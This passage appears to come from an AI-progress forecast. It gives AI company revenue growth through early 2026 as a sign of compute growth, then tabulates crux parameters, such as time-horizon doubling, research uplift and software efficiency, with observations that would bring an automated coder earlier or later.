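Revenue is an early sign of growth in computing power because it pays for the hardware. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. Much of this acceleration occurred because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about 10x a year, became a larger share of the total. Todd asks whether Anthropic can sustain that rate once it accounts for most of the revenue.

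| Crux parameter | Would bring the AC earlier | Would move the AC later |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | Doublings in under 4 months on METR's new, longer tasks | A return to about 7 months |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | Each doubling takes less effective compute at horizons of weeks or months | Each doubling takes as much effective compute as before, or more |
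| Horizon an AC needs | AIs complete month-long company projects that staff accept unchanged | AIs pass longer tests, but maintainers still reject half the work |
| Uplift today | A randomised trial at an AI company finds 4x or more | The same trial finds 1.5x or less |
| Doubling time of the gain, or automation slowness | Repeated surveys of the same staff show the gain doubling in under 5 months | The share of tasks that AI has automated levels off well below 100% |
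| Labour's exponent | Progress speeds up when uplift rises and computing power does not | Staff report more uplift, but progress keeps its old pace |
| Diminishing returns, β | The rate of discoveries in algorithms keeps rising | Each improvement takes much more research effort than the last |
| Growth in software efficiency | Loss keeps falling at its 2026 rate and benchmark scores speed up too | Loss returns to its old pace once OpenAI's delayed gains run out |
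| AI's share of the current speed-up | Anthropic's scores rise even faster in 2027 | Scores keep rising at about twice the old rate, or slow down |
| Growth in computing power | Anthropic's revenue keeps growing about 10x a year | Its growth falls to the 3x to 4x a year typical of OpenAI |
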